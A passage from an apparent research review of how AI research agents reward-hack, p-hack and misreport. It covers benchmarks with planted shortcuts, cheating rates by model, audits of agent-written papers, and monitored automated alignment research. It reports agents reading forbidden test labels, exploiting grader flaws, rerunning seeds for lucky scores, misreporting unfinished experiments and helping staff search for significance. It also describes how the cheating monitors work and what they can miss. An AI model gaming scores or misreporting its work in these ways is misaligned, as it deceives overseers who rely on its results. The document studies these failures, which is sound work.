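where x is the list of measured features, β holds the weights an honest method can learn, and b is an offset specific to the source. An agent could look up b by averaging the known values for that source. This worked on the public test, which contained the same sources, but not on the hidden one, which contained new sources. In another task, public test rows had near-copies in the training data, so the agent could copy their answers. The third task had nothing to find. Its features were random noise and its labels were coin flips, so the only honest result was a null.

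Two judging models classified 57 percent of the submitted solutions as reward hacking. The rate was 83 percent for shared sources, 73 percent for near-copies and 16 percent for pure noise. The noise task is the test most like a null result in research, and in most of those runs the agent did not submit a false gain.

The 16 percent probably includes some runs in which the agent did nothing wrong. The smallest version of the task had 20 test rows, and the instructions told agents to keep any change that improved the public score. Someone who guessed 20 coin flips ten times and kept the best score would average about 67 percent. The judges could count a gain like this as reward hacking because it disappeared on the hidden test, although the agent had only followed instructions. On the other hand, agents often read the forbidden test labels and used them to compare candidate models, and the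 judges did not count this if the final solution showed no benefit. The judges also agreed least on this task, with one flagging 12 percent of runs and the other 21 percent.

The high rates on the other two tasks need similarly careful interpretation. Averaging by source is a sensible method if future data will come from the same sources, and the basic prompt did not say otherwise. NIST, the American standards agency, argues that a loophole undermines a measurement whether or not the model recognized it as a loophole. That is right for anyone who wants to use the score, but it means the 57 percent is not a rate of knowing misconduct.

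Half of the runs included a warning against leakage, duplicates and overlapping sources, which makes honest mistakes a less likely explanation. The rate fell only from 60 to 54 percent with the warning. Most of the drop came from GPT-5.4, which fell from 62 to 38 percent, while DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 51 to 59. Many agents also recognised what they were doing. In 35 percent of the Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs that both judges flagged, the agent explicitly questioned whether its shortcut was valid and submitted it anyway.

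Prasad and colleagues had seen a more hopeful result in a pilot experiment, where an instruction to log every experiment reduced cheating from two of three runs to none of three. In the main study, where all agents had to keep a log, they asked some agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it. The cheating rate was 56 percent both with and without this request. They reported both the promising six-run pilot and the larger study that did not confirm it, as researchers should.

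### Cheating rates by model

The newest models appear to cheat much less on some tests. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, covering 20 models in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the rates for Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1 percent), Grok 4.7 (50.9 percent) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8 percent).

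Gray Swan defines cheating broadly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up disk space and deleted a large file another team was still using. This is a serious fault, but it has little to do with reporting a null result, so a low score on the tracker does not show that a model reports its failed experiments.

The British government's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its own tests of models' hacking skills. It counted a model as cheating if it went outside the scope of the task or broke an explicit rule. The institute calls its figures lower bounds because the model that reviewed the runs could miss cases. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), GPT-5.4 had the highest rate of the five models tested and tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs.

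| Test | Kind of task | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaman | Multi-step computing tasks with honest solutions | 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) |
| Prasad and colleagues | Modelling data with a planted shortcut | 20.8% (Kimi K2.5) | 76.1% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| UK AISI | Finding and exploiting security flaws | 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) | 14.1% (GPT-5.4) |
| Gray Swan | Ordinary tasks for a user | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

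How often a model cheats depends as much on the test as on the model. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14 percent of the British security tests, the highest rate of five models, and in 50 percent of the *BAITBENCH* runs, the second-lowest rate of seven. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the advocacy organisation MIRI, cites a finding by the evaluator METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts at an early version of one set of tasks.

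A low cheating rate can also come from low effort. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate in *BAITBENCH*, but more than half of its runs recorded no experiments at all. Among the runs that did, its rate was 47 percent. A developer who chose an agent by its cheating rate alone might pick one that often doesn't do the work.

Groups of agents have also cheated despite rules against it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a Google DeepMind case study from September 2026 in which one agent working on mathematical conjectures found a flaw in the grader and others copied its exploit.

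### Why agents chase the score

Training is the best-supported explanation. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. If the scoring program gives cheating the same high score as honest success, training strengthens both. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes models that learned to satisfy an automatic checker without doing the reasoning it was meant to test.

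Thaman compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, which learned its later skills mostly from example answers, cheated 0.6 percent of the time, compared with 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned them through reinforcement learning. All of their later training differed, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap. Reinforcement learning also need not increase cheating, since developers can reward honest behaviour too. The British institute also thinks that cheating depends heavily on training methods, not just on capability. Results on Gray Swan's test fit that view, since two Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, differ by 55 points.

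None of the experiments here tests whether models imitate a scientific literature with few null results. The closest evidence is about agents copying each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. When the shared record of teammates' work was empty, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated.

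An accepted cheat gives an agent an example to copy and also shows that the trick works. Vaid partly separated these effects by changing only the label, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", so agents do follow precedent. But a teammate's program on the same problem is a much stronger cue than the general tone of published papers, and some results suggest that the literature's influence is not strong. Agent Laboratory reported accuracies near 50 percent, and the coding agents in the immigration study declined to support the hypothesis in 35 of 40 runs when nobody pushed them.

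The tools a harness gives a model seem to have a modest effect. Prasad and colleagues moved GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to a different coding harness and found no significant change in either model, though Zhong and colleagues saw more cheating with more elaborate tools, at least on large projects. The information and rewards a harness provides matter much more. Thaman removed most cheating by closing shortcuts, and Luo and colleagues changed which experiment went forward just by reversing the test scores.

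Agents may also report a finding because they disregard a null result, rather than to get a better score. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a study of 619 chemistry reasoning tasks. Agents ignored evidence at least once in 68 percent of the tasks, and changed their output in response to contradictory evidence only 26 percent of the time. The study did not use reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so current agents may do better. Even so, an agent that keeps its hypothesis after a failed experiment would write much the same paper as one trying to raise its score.

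### How to tell the explanations apart

All of these explanations could be true at once, and most existing experiments change several possible causes together. To separate them, researchers would need to change one cause at a time on tasks with a known null result, like those with coin-flip labels in *BAITBENCH*.

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Training for scores | Train two copies of a model, one rewarded only for high scores and one also rewarded for accurate reports of failure | The first copy rescues more nulls in the same harness |
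| Imitation of the literature | Train two copies further on papers, one set with 2 percent null results and one with 50 percent | The first copy leaves more nulls out when both write up identical logs |
| Selection by the harness | Keep the model, but hide test scores from the selection mechanism and give the writer every run | The papers become accurate although the model has not changed |
| Ignoring evidence | Give the agent unexpected positive results as well as unexpected nulls | It overlooks both about equally often |

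The harness experiment is the easiest because it requires no training, and any developer with access to the harness code could run it. The experiment on ignored evidence is nearly as easy, and it separates two explanations that predict the same behavior when every surprise is a null result. An agent chasing a score should notice a surprising success quickly and overlook only the failures.

Training experiments cost more, and a small model may not behave like a large one. These experiments also need many runs. If agents rescue 16 percent of null results, detecting a change that halves that rate with 80 percent power takes about 260 runs in each group.

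## Audits of agent-written papers and working systems

Controlled experiments give an agent one dataset or one score to work on. In ordinary use, an agent may spend days on a whole project and write the paper itself, or answer requests from staff who have a product to launch. Researchers have audited both kinds of work, and their findings conflict. In one audit, 114 of 135 agent-written papers failed on integrity. In another, researchers read the logs of two long projects and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments.

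### Follow-up papers for ten scientists

For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) recruited ten scientists, most with ties to US Department of Energy laboratories. The scientists proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers that, as far as they knew, nobody had published. Some asked for an improvement, such as a faster way to reconstruct a function from measurements. About half were exploratory, such as finding out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate. Nine agents attempted all 15 problems with no time limit, using the original paper, its code and data, and the internet.

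The instructions set rules of conduct in advance, including that every number in the paper must trace to a log entry. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then compared each paper with its code and logs, answering a list of integrity questions four times. A paper that failed any question failed the check.

Only 21 papers passed. GPT-6 Astra itself wrote 11 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote six and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote four. No paper by the other six agents passed. The table lists the kinds of failure, and many papers had more than one.

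| Kind of failure | Papers (of 135) |
|---|---|
| The paper does not match its code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent never completed | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| Results for the baseline method are misreported | 15 |
| Results typed into the code appear as computed | 2 |

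The three most common failures are false descriptions of the work, which may or may not make the result look better. The next three are peeking at held-out data, slanting a comparison and understating the baseline. These are more likely to include rescued null results, because each would help a useless method look good.

The rule that one failed question fails the whole paper explains some of the failures, but only among the better agents. If papers had needed to pass only 90 percent of the integrity questions, 13 of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers would have passed, along with nine each from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The other six agents would still have had no passing papers.

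A paper can describe an experiment that never ran even if the agent didn't intend to deceive anyone. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished, but took the list of experiments from the launch script instead of the plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments never started, and the agent kept relying on it in later reviews. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 submissions and found this sort of lenient self-checking in 58.

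In another of their examples, the agent seems to have handled a null result better. GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the baseline on one split of the data but lost to it when fitted to the full dataset. After many attempts at improvement, the agent acknowledged that the method missed the scientist's target and did worse on all three materials used to test transfer. It then wrote the paper around those outcomes. Lee and colleagues don't object to the negative finding, but they classify the case as insufficient backtracking because the agent stopped pursuing an objective it had been given. However, a developer who trains agents to keep trying until they hit the target could teach them to rerun experiments without disclosing the earlier attempts.

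### Real numbers in the wrong place

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked whether agents had made up the results in the 114 failing papers that Lee and colleagues describe as "not honest". They labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand, and 211 of these were reported results rather than settings or extraction errors. The agents' files did not support 53 of the 211, but 47 of those 53 did appear in the files for a different experiment, measure or run. The other six appeared nowhere, though some may be results that the agent computed and did not save. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers are real numbers in the wrong place.

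The errors range from trivial to serious. One paper described 400 rounds of training where the logs show 320, and another claimed ten seeds where the agent had run nine. One paper credited its new method with a fidelity of 0.9992 that came from a run of the baseline. In another case, a number reported as a measure of extra computing operations matched only a log line recording how many seconds a step had taken.

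Some papers also gave a single seed's result as the average over several seeds. If that seed had the best result, this would look like a silent rerun; otherwise, it would look like a copying error. The labels record where each number came from, but not whether the mistake made the method look better. Comparing each wrong number with the right one would help tell the two apart, because careless errors should hurt the agent's hypothesis about as often as they help it.

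The judge gave failing marks on 52 percent of the questions about whether the paper matched the code, but on only 5 percent of those about selective reporting. This is the best evidence in the benchmark that agents were not rescuing null results on a large scale. The true rate of selective reporting could be higher, though, because 128 of the 135 submissions lacked some of the required files or records, such as a plan written before the evaluation, training logs for each seed or a list of everything the agent had attempted. Without a complete list of runs, the judge could not easily notice that one was missing.

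Alfaqeeh and colleagues also summarise InnovationEval (Owen, 2026), a case study in which selective reporting was the main problem. Without being asked for a better number, agents carried out many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained after Owen removed the selection that the task did not allow.

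GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers, including its own, and gave its own the highest marks. To test the judge, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers in a different harness. Claude also found the OpenAI agents' papers the cleanest by a wide margin, so favouritism probably does not explain the ranking. But Claude passed 12 of the 30 papers, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. A more lenient judge would have produced an overall failure rate below 84 percent, and nobody has established which of the two judges is more accurate.

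### Two projects that ended in negative papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied fewer projects in much greater depth. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike the data it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls and a separate computing budget. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

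The agents had reasons to exaggerate. They had been informed that reviewers would use the NeurIPS criteria, and they could consult AI reviewers, including one in their own harness that never recommended acceptance. Before the experiment, 7 of 11 collaborators predicted that an agent would p-hack or cherry-pick, and 4 predicted that it would misreport an experiment's success.

Kirgis and colleagues read the raw model calls and all the code the agents had saved. They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments or data to support a more compelling conclusion. Instead, the agents backed away from claims their results did not support. In the personas project, the agent planned to announce that trained traits carry over to behaviours it had not trained, but dropped the claim after an early test gave a null result. A later comparison with a rival method overturned its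 new headline claim, and it accepted that result too. Given an extra day, it tested a new method for nine hours as a last attempt, and recorded that the method failed.

Part of the credit goes to the harness, which included instructions for each main agent to double-check the work it delegated to subagents. In five instances a subagent invented or misrepresented results, and the main agent caught all five before the final draft. Without the instruction to double-check, the same model might have produced papers with false numbers.

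A clean log also doesn't rule out forking paths. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, wrote that its results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices" and thought the agent had hand-picked the main traits it studied.

The tabular project raises a different worry, that one-sided debugging could have biased the paper towards a negative finding. The agent tried six approaches, rejected all of them within fourteen hours and decided to write a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Later, a replication on a second model briefly seemed to reverse this finding. The agent checked the statistics and found a real error, but by then a positive result would have ruined the paper, so the agent had more reason to look for errors in positive results than in negative ones.

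The team then repeated the tabular project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness. That agent registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding, but its experiments were again too small.

### A society that gave credit for negative results

In a larger study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research platform alphaXiv, 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories worked as a scientific community for twelve weeks. According to *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), the agents wrote 936 studies, reviewed each other's work and founded a journal. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Most of the experiments trained or probed small language models, so other agents could check a result by running the code.

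In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected claims they had not yet published. They made 32 corrections in all, often within hours. Negative results came to earn the same credit as positive ones, and from then on other agents cited them just as often. Only 22.6 percent of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. In the human political science articles that Briggs and colleagues examined, 94 percent of abstracts reported a significant result. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is so large that the agents can hardly have been following human researchers' publishing habits.

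The equal credit may be the reason, though the study had no comparison society that rewarded only positive results. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) describes another agent community with a similar rule, in which credit goes to the proposal for an experiment, so a laboratory loses no credit for a negative result. That community's papers also include negative results and a failed prediction, but they come from a small number of rounds and have had no outside review. In controlled trials in the 936-agent study, agents that could see each other's scores crowded around an early leader and explored less, which is another hint that scores affect agents' behavior.

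The 936 agents also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from. Auditing agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested. *Into the Unknown*, by contrast, found that 85 of 135 papers contained numbers that contradicted the evidence.

But a number can match its file and still come from a bad experiment. During a pause in normal refereeing, the agent that edited the journal read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious fault in each. One program looked up the answer key, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and a third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7 percent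 to 64.6 percent, and the result was no longer significant. The original figure would have passed the ledger check because the program had produced it.

Later, a guest editor turned 276 referee criticisms into scripts and ran them on the saved data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion. This shows that accurate numbers often supported a mistaken conclusion, but it does not mean that half of all the papers were wrong, because referees aim at weak points. Agents also mistook equipment failures for scientific findings. At one point they plotted thousands of errors caused by a request limit and called the pattern a "collapse" of self-improvement.

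Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than humans' research. Maier cautions that the ratings came from two AI models that read only the text of the papers, and that the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories scored about the same as human ones. The process around the agents seems to have mattered more than the use of agents itself.

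### Weak nulls reported as findings

Agents in both projects overstated null results, which is the opposite mistake to rescuing them. They ran experiments too small to detect much and concluded that no effect existed. Of 552 abstracts with null results in the 936-agent society, 68 percent treated a nonsignificant result as proof that no effect existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the tabular paper, objected to the "huge leap" from a few failed signals to the claim that no signal inside the model could work.

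The original honesty experiment shows how little such a null is worth. Its power to detect a 5-point gain was about 37 percent, so it would miss a real gain of that size 63 percent of the time. If π is the share of tested ideas that work and α is the false-positive rate, then

share of nulls that are correct = (1 − α)(1 − π) / [(1 − α)(1 − π) + (1 − power) × π]

| Share of ideas that work | Chance that an idea is useless, before the test | After a null with 37% power | After a null with 80% power |
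|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 90% | 93% | 98% |
| One in two | 50% | 60% | 83% |

When only one idea in ten works, an agent that reports every null result as proof of no effect will usually be right, but it would be right nearly as often without running the experiment. When half the ideas work, four in ten of its negative claims will be false.

Weak tests also distort what an agent does next. Kirgis and colleagues found that their agents tested the most ambitious hypothesis first, rejected it after a small experiment, did the same with the next one, and so settled on the weakest idea. An agent that drops each idea after one test with 37 percent power will discard nearly two thirds of the ideas that would have worked. These agents could have run bigger tests, since both finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

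The instructions may have encouraged the error, because the agents had to produce a paper and could not abstain. A project that had learned very little still had to end in a claim. Some collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result resembled reward hacking. Kirgis and colleagues did not count it as such, because they reserved the term for papers that win high scores with marketable but unsupported results. Yet overclaiming a null result and rescuing one both turn an inconclusive experiment into a definite finding. The survey by Schneider and colleagues showed that human researchers often overclaim null results too.

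### Automated economics papers

The Social Catalyst Lab's APE project has a larger collection of economics papers, which agents wrote in full with no human guidance. The papers use real data to estimate the effects of public policies. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* describes how the economist Scott Cunningham extracted all 651 papers with Claude Code and sent them to an OpenAI model for analysis. The title raises the question of whether the agents p-hack, and the main aim was to learn how agents think researchers present such findings to readers.

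In a later newsletter, *Claude Code 45*, Cunningham (2026) writes that the lab's agents are cautious about their findings, seem to make an effort to verify the mechanisms they propose and are "honest with what they find". This is one economist's impression and does not give a rate of p-hacking. Cautious wording is also weak evidence against p-hacking, because an agent could try fifty specifications and describe the best one cautiously.

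The same newsletter reports an experiment that bears more directly on what biases an agent. Cunningham gave 300 agents the same American data and asked them to estimate how minimum wages affect employment. One group also read a short summary of earlier research that found job losses, another read a summary of the same length about research that found no effect, and a third read neither. Cunningham didn't ask any of the groups for a particular answer.

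In the first half of the experiment, all 150 agents had to use the same statistical method, which compares states that raised their minimum wage with states that had not. The three groups produced broadly similar estimates. In the second half, the agents could choose among three methods, including an older kind of regression that can also use states with earlier increases as comparisons. Agents that had read about job losses chose the older method about 24 percentage points more often than the other groups, and on average they found larger losses. Cunningham thinks this happened mainly because the method let them use longer periods of data and the size of each increase.

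The shift probably doesn't come from agents copying the methods in the summaries, because the research that found no effect had mostly used the older method too. It suggests that background reading can change an agent's estimates when the agent has enough freedom to choose its analysis. Alizadeh and colleagues found that estimates did not clearly change when they told agents what to believe, but each of their groups had only 20 runs per agent, compared with 50 agents in each of Cunningham's. An auditor who read only the prompts would find no request for a negative result in either experiment.

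### Staff who wanted a significant result

At Meta, the pressure to rescue null results came from the people using the agent. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* describes the company's agent, in which the language model chooses which procedures to run and in what order, and ordinary code does all the calculations. The software won't produce a formal report unless each table and figure is linked to the output of an analysis tool.

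This design should prevent most of the faults that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found, since a figure in a table cannot easily come to differ from its source. It does not prevent p-hacking, because the model still chooses the analysis and can report a chance result with every number correct. Some employees asked it to search for significant results. One wanted to know whether the new version of a product was significantly better or worse in any seven-day period. In a four-week test of a change with no effect, checking each week separately would produce at least one significant result about 19 percent of the time. Sliding the seven-day window along one day at a time gives even more chances.

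The agent sometimes went along with such requests, and it also suggested dropping unfavourable days. The Meta team attributes both behaviours to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. The team adds that the cost of an analyst's time no longer limits such searches.

Removing days from an analysis is sometimes right. When an employee asked the same agent about a strange metric, the agent found in ten minutes that the system had counted the metric twice on days when the versions of the experiment rotated. Anyone analysing that experiment should have corrected or excluded those days. But the employee who asked for valid reasons to remove a particular date had started from the significance of the result and wanted a fault that would justify the removal. If the agent had found one, it should have checked every other day for the same fault, including the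 favourable days.

Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time windows, exclusions added after someone has seen the results, and tests extended after a look at the data. People may still explore freely when they are tracking down a fault, but a decision to launch a product should rest on the metrics, success criteria and duration fixed before the test began. The team says that p-hacking occurred in "a number of sessions" and that users occasionally succeeded, but gives no rate, so the audits show that the problem occurs in a working system but not how common it is. Almost half of all requests were simply for results, so most sessions may have given the agent little opportunity to p-hack.

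### Why the audits disagree

The clearest disagreement is over Claude Opus 4.8. It failed the integrity check on all 15 of its papers in *Into the Unknown*, but Kirgis and colleagues found nothing hidden or misrepresented in the two projects it ran for them, and because both results are for the same model, a difference between models cannot explain the disagreement.

| Audit | Where the pressure came from | What counted as misconduct | What the auditors found |
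|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Success targets set by scientists | Any important mismatch between the paper and the work | 114 of 135 papers failed |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Reviews by conference standards | Hiding or misrepresenting work to support a stronger conclusion | None in the final papers |
| 936-agent society, as told by Maier | Little, once negative results earned equal credit | Gaps between the claim and the code or data | Accurate numbers, frequent overclaiming |
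| *Learnings and Pitfalls* | Staff who wanted positive results | Searching for significance, late exclusions and extended tests | Some p-hacking, rate unknown |

Much of the conflict arises because the audits counted different things. A paper that claims ten seeds when the agent ran nine fails under Lee and colleagues' rules, but Kirgis and colleagues would probably not count it as misconduct unless the extra seed made the conclusion more compelling. Conversely, a paper that draws a sweeping conclusion from a weak null could pass a check of its numbers against its logs. The 84 percent failure rate is therefore not the share of agents that cheat, nor is the clean log review proof that agents don't.

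Chance could also account for some of the difference. If an agent rescued a null result in one project out of five, two projects would both be clean 64 percent of the time. Adding the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol lowers this only to 51 percent. Although the case studies provide strong evidence of what happened in those projects, there are too few of them to reliably estimate how often agents misbehave.

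Audit results differ greatly between models given the same tasks and rules. In *Into the Unknown*, 11 of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed, while none from six other agents did. Papers from longer runs scored worse on integrity overall, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that this association disappeared after they controlled for agent and problem, so run length does not explain the gap.

The scoring and the task affect what an agent can do with a null result. Kirgis's agents could turn a failed idea into a negative paper, and the 936 agents lost no credit for doing so. The agents in InnovationEval were trying to show improvements on a set of datasets, and they picked their luckiest runs. Similarly, in the experiments with planted shortcuts, agents were more likely to misbehave when a better score was attainable. But scoring cannot fully explain this, because the agents in *Into the Unknown*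 also had targets to meet, and the judge rarely detected selective reporting.

Agents seem to respond differently to pressure from a person than to pressure to publish. Opus 4.8 responded to fifteen rounds of bad reviews by narrowing its claims and adding caveats, whereas Meta's agent sometimes helped an employee look for a favourable week after a single request. In a sense, each agent did what it was asked, since the reviewers had asked for better research and the employee for a significant result. The two systems also used different models and harnesses, so this comparison is only suggestive. A direct test would give one agent the same null result several times, with a critical reviewer in some runs and a hopeful manager in others, and grade all the reports by the same rules.

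## What the logs of automated alignment research show

Three published records, two from Anthropic and one from the research organisation Arcadia Impact, describe teams of automated alignment researchers, which are research agents that work on AI alignment. The agents saw a score for each attempt and could try again. In every project, some of them reran an experiment hoping to get a better score by chance, although nobody had set a trap for them or asked for a significant result.

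The harnesses also kept the failed attempts, which human teams usually leave out of their papers, so reruns are much easier to find in the logs than in a finished paper.

### Nine agents and a recovered gap of 0.97

The earliest record, from April 2026, concerns how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for humans who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, scored each method by how much of the performance gap it recovered:

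recovered gap = (strong model's score − weak model's score) / (best possible score − weak model's score)

The best possible score is the strong model's score when it trains on correct labels. If the weak model scored 60 percent and the best possible score were 80 percent, a recovered gap of 0.23 would mean a score of 64.6 percent, and 0.97 would mean 79.4 percent.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, sharing their findings and code, and reached 0.97 in five days. The computing and model calls cost about $18,000.

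The agents could send predictions to a server for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned their test set into a validation set. In what they call an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, used the best-scoring one to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process.

This goes further than the silent rerun in the honesty experiment, where the agent picked one lucky score and stopped, because here each round built on the previous round's winner. Some seeds do produce better models, so part of each gain may have been real and carried over to the next generation. But the agent chose each winner by its test score, so the real improvement could only be measured on new data.

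Some agents also worked out a few test labels from changes in the score, or found ways to answer the maths and coding questions without the weak model. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the environment. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which announced the results, states that the team detected and disqualified hacked entries. The record shows that agents select seeds, but neither account gives a count.

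Results on other data are the best check on the 0.97. The agents had developed their methods on a dataset of chat responses, and the researchers then applied two of the best ones to maths and coding, adjusting the settings but not the methods. One recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and 0.47 on coding, about twice what the best human-tuned method had recovered on coding. The other recovered 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on coding. A lucky random seed on chat data would not help with maths, so at least the first method seems to be a real advance.

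The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. Their best configuration improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise, and they reported it that way. They suspect they implemented the method poorly, since they tried only one simple way of reading the model's preferences. They may be right, and readers can judge that explanation because the report includes the null result.

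The implications of this null result for the 0.97 are less clear. Anthropic's announcement calls the method tested the agents' most effective, but according to the technical account, that method had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the chat data. The production test therefore doesn't seem to have covered the agents' best method. It also can't show whether agents would report such a null result, because humans ran the test and wrote it up.

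### 39 flagged methods out of 1,601

The second record comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), which covers a larger project with a stricter harness. Agents worked on ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it in a small model.

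An agent proposed a method and described it in writing before seeing any result. Once a monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks, and a shared leaderboard ranked the methods. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method had closed:

share closed = (trained model's score − untrained model's score) / (1 − untrained model's score)

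The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that failed to improve even one benchmark scored zero.

For all ten problems, the agents' top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on a benchmark that no agent had seen. The methods chosen for further testing also did better on almost every comparison in a separate audit, in which another model held conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour. The researchers had not used this audit to choose the methods.

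After the runs, a monitor searched the agents' records for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of the 39, the agent had rerun the same model, hoping that noise would raise its score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model" and concluded that replication was the rational move. In ten cases, agents had built training data that imitated a benchmark. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, through a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well, and none became the method that the researchers reported.

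The reported scores are still somewhat inflated, as Chen and colleagues point out when they compare the agents with 28 human researchers. The agents' figure for each problem is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it is biased upwards even if no agent misbehaves, like the best of several reruns. Most of the human researchers submitted only one idea, without a chance to improve it, and the team trained each idea with three seeds.

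Noise also affected the checks for side effects. The harness rejected a method for damaging the model's general abilities only if the trained model's 95 percent confidence interval lay entirely below the untrained model's. According to an appendix to Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version of the paper, this meant that with samples of 200 to 300 questions, a method could pass unless it lowered a score by more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores on a test of following precise instructions fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

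None of these drops was large enough to fail the check. But if the methods had no effect on this ability and the ten results were independent, the chance of all ten dropping would be about one in a thousand. According to the appendix, the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that abilities are unchanged. Yet the abstract of one early version described the agents as "preserving general capability", which the retitled paper changes to "largely preserving". The first wording is a case of taking a weak null result as evidence of no harm, a mistake that agents in the audits also made often.

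An agent that can submit many models gets many chances to pass such a check by luck. In a separate week-long experiment, 12 agents submitted 227 versions of a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The harness rejected versions that had become too quick to refuse harmless requests. Twelve versions outscored the eventual winner, and the harness rejected all of them at least partly for this reason. The winner passed because the lower end of its confidence interval fell 0.001 below the limit on a scale from 1 to 10. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this verdict has real measurement noise.

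### Is 2.4 percent low?

The 2.4 percent figure is a share of methods, and each team of five agents produced about 160 methods. If each method independently had a 2.4 percent chance of involving cheating, a team would have about a 98 percent chance of at least one case. Cheating attempts probably cluster, so some teams may have had none and others many. Still, cheating could occur in most projects even when the rate per method is low.

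The true rate is hard to determine because of how the monitor worked. Claude Sonnet 5 read each record in sections and rated each section from 1 (legitimate research) to 5 (a cheat that the agent carried out). A rating of 4 or above anywhere in the record counted as an attempt. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the flagged records in full to confirm them. This second reading removes false alarms, but it can't catch attempts that the first reading missed, because nobody reread the records with lower ratings.

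Chen and colleagues give no estimate of how many attempts the monitor missed. If it caught half of all attempts, the true rate would be 4.9 percent, and if it caught a quarter, 9.7 percent. A good way to estimate the share it catches would be to insert known cheats into some of the records and count how many the monitor flags.

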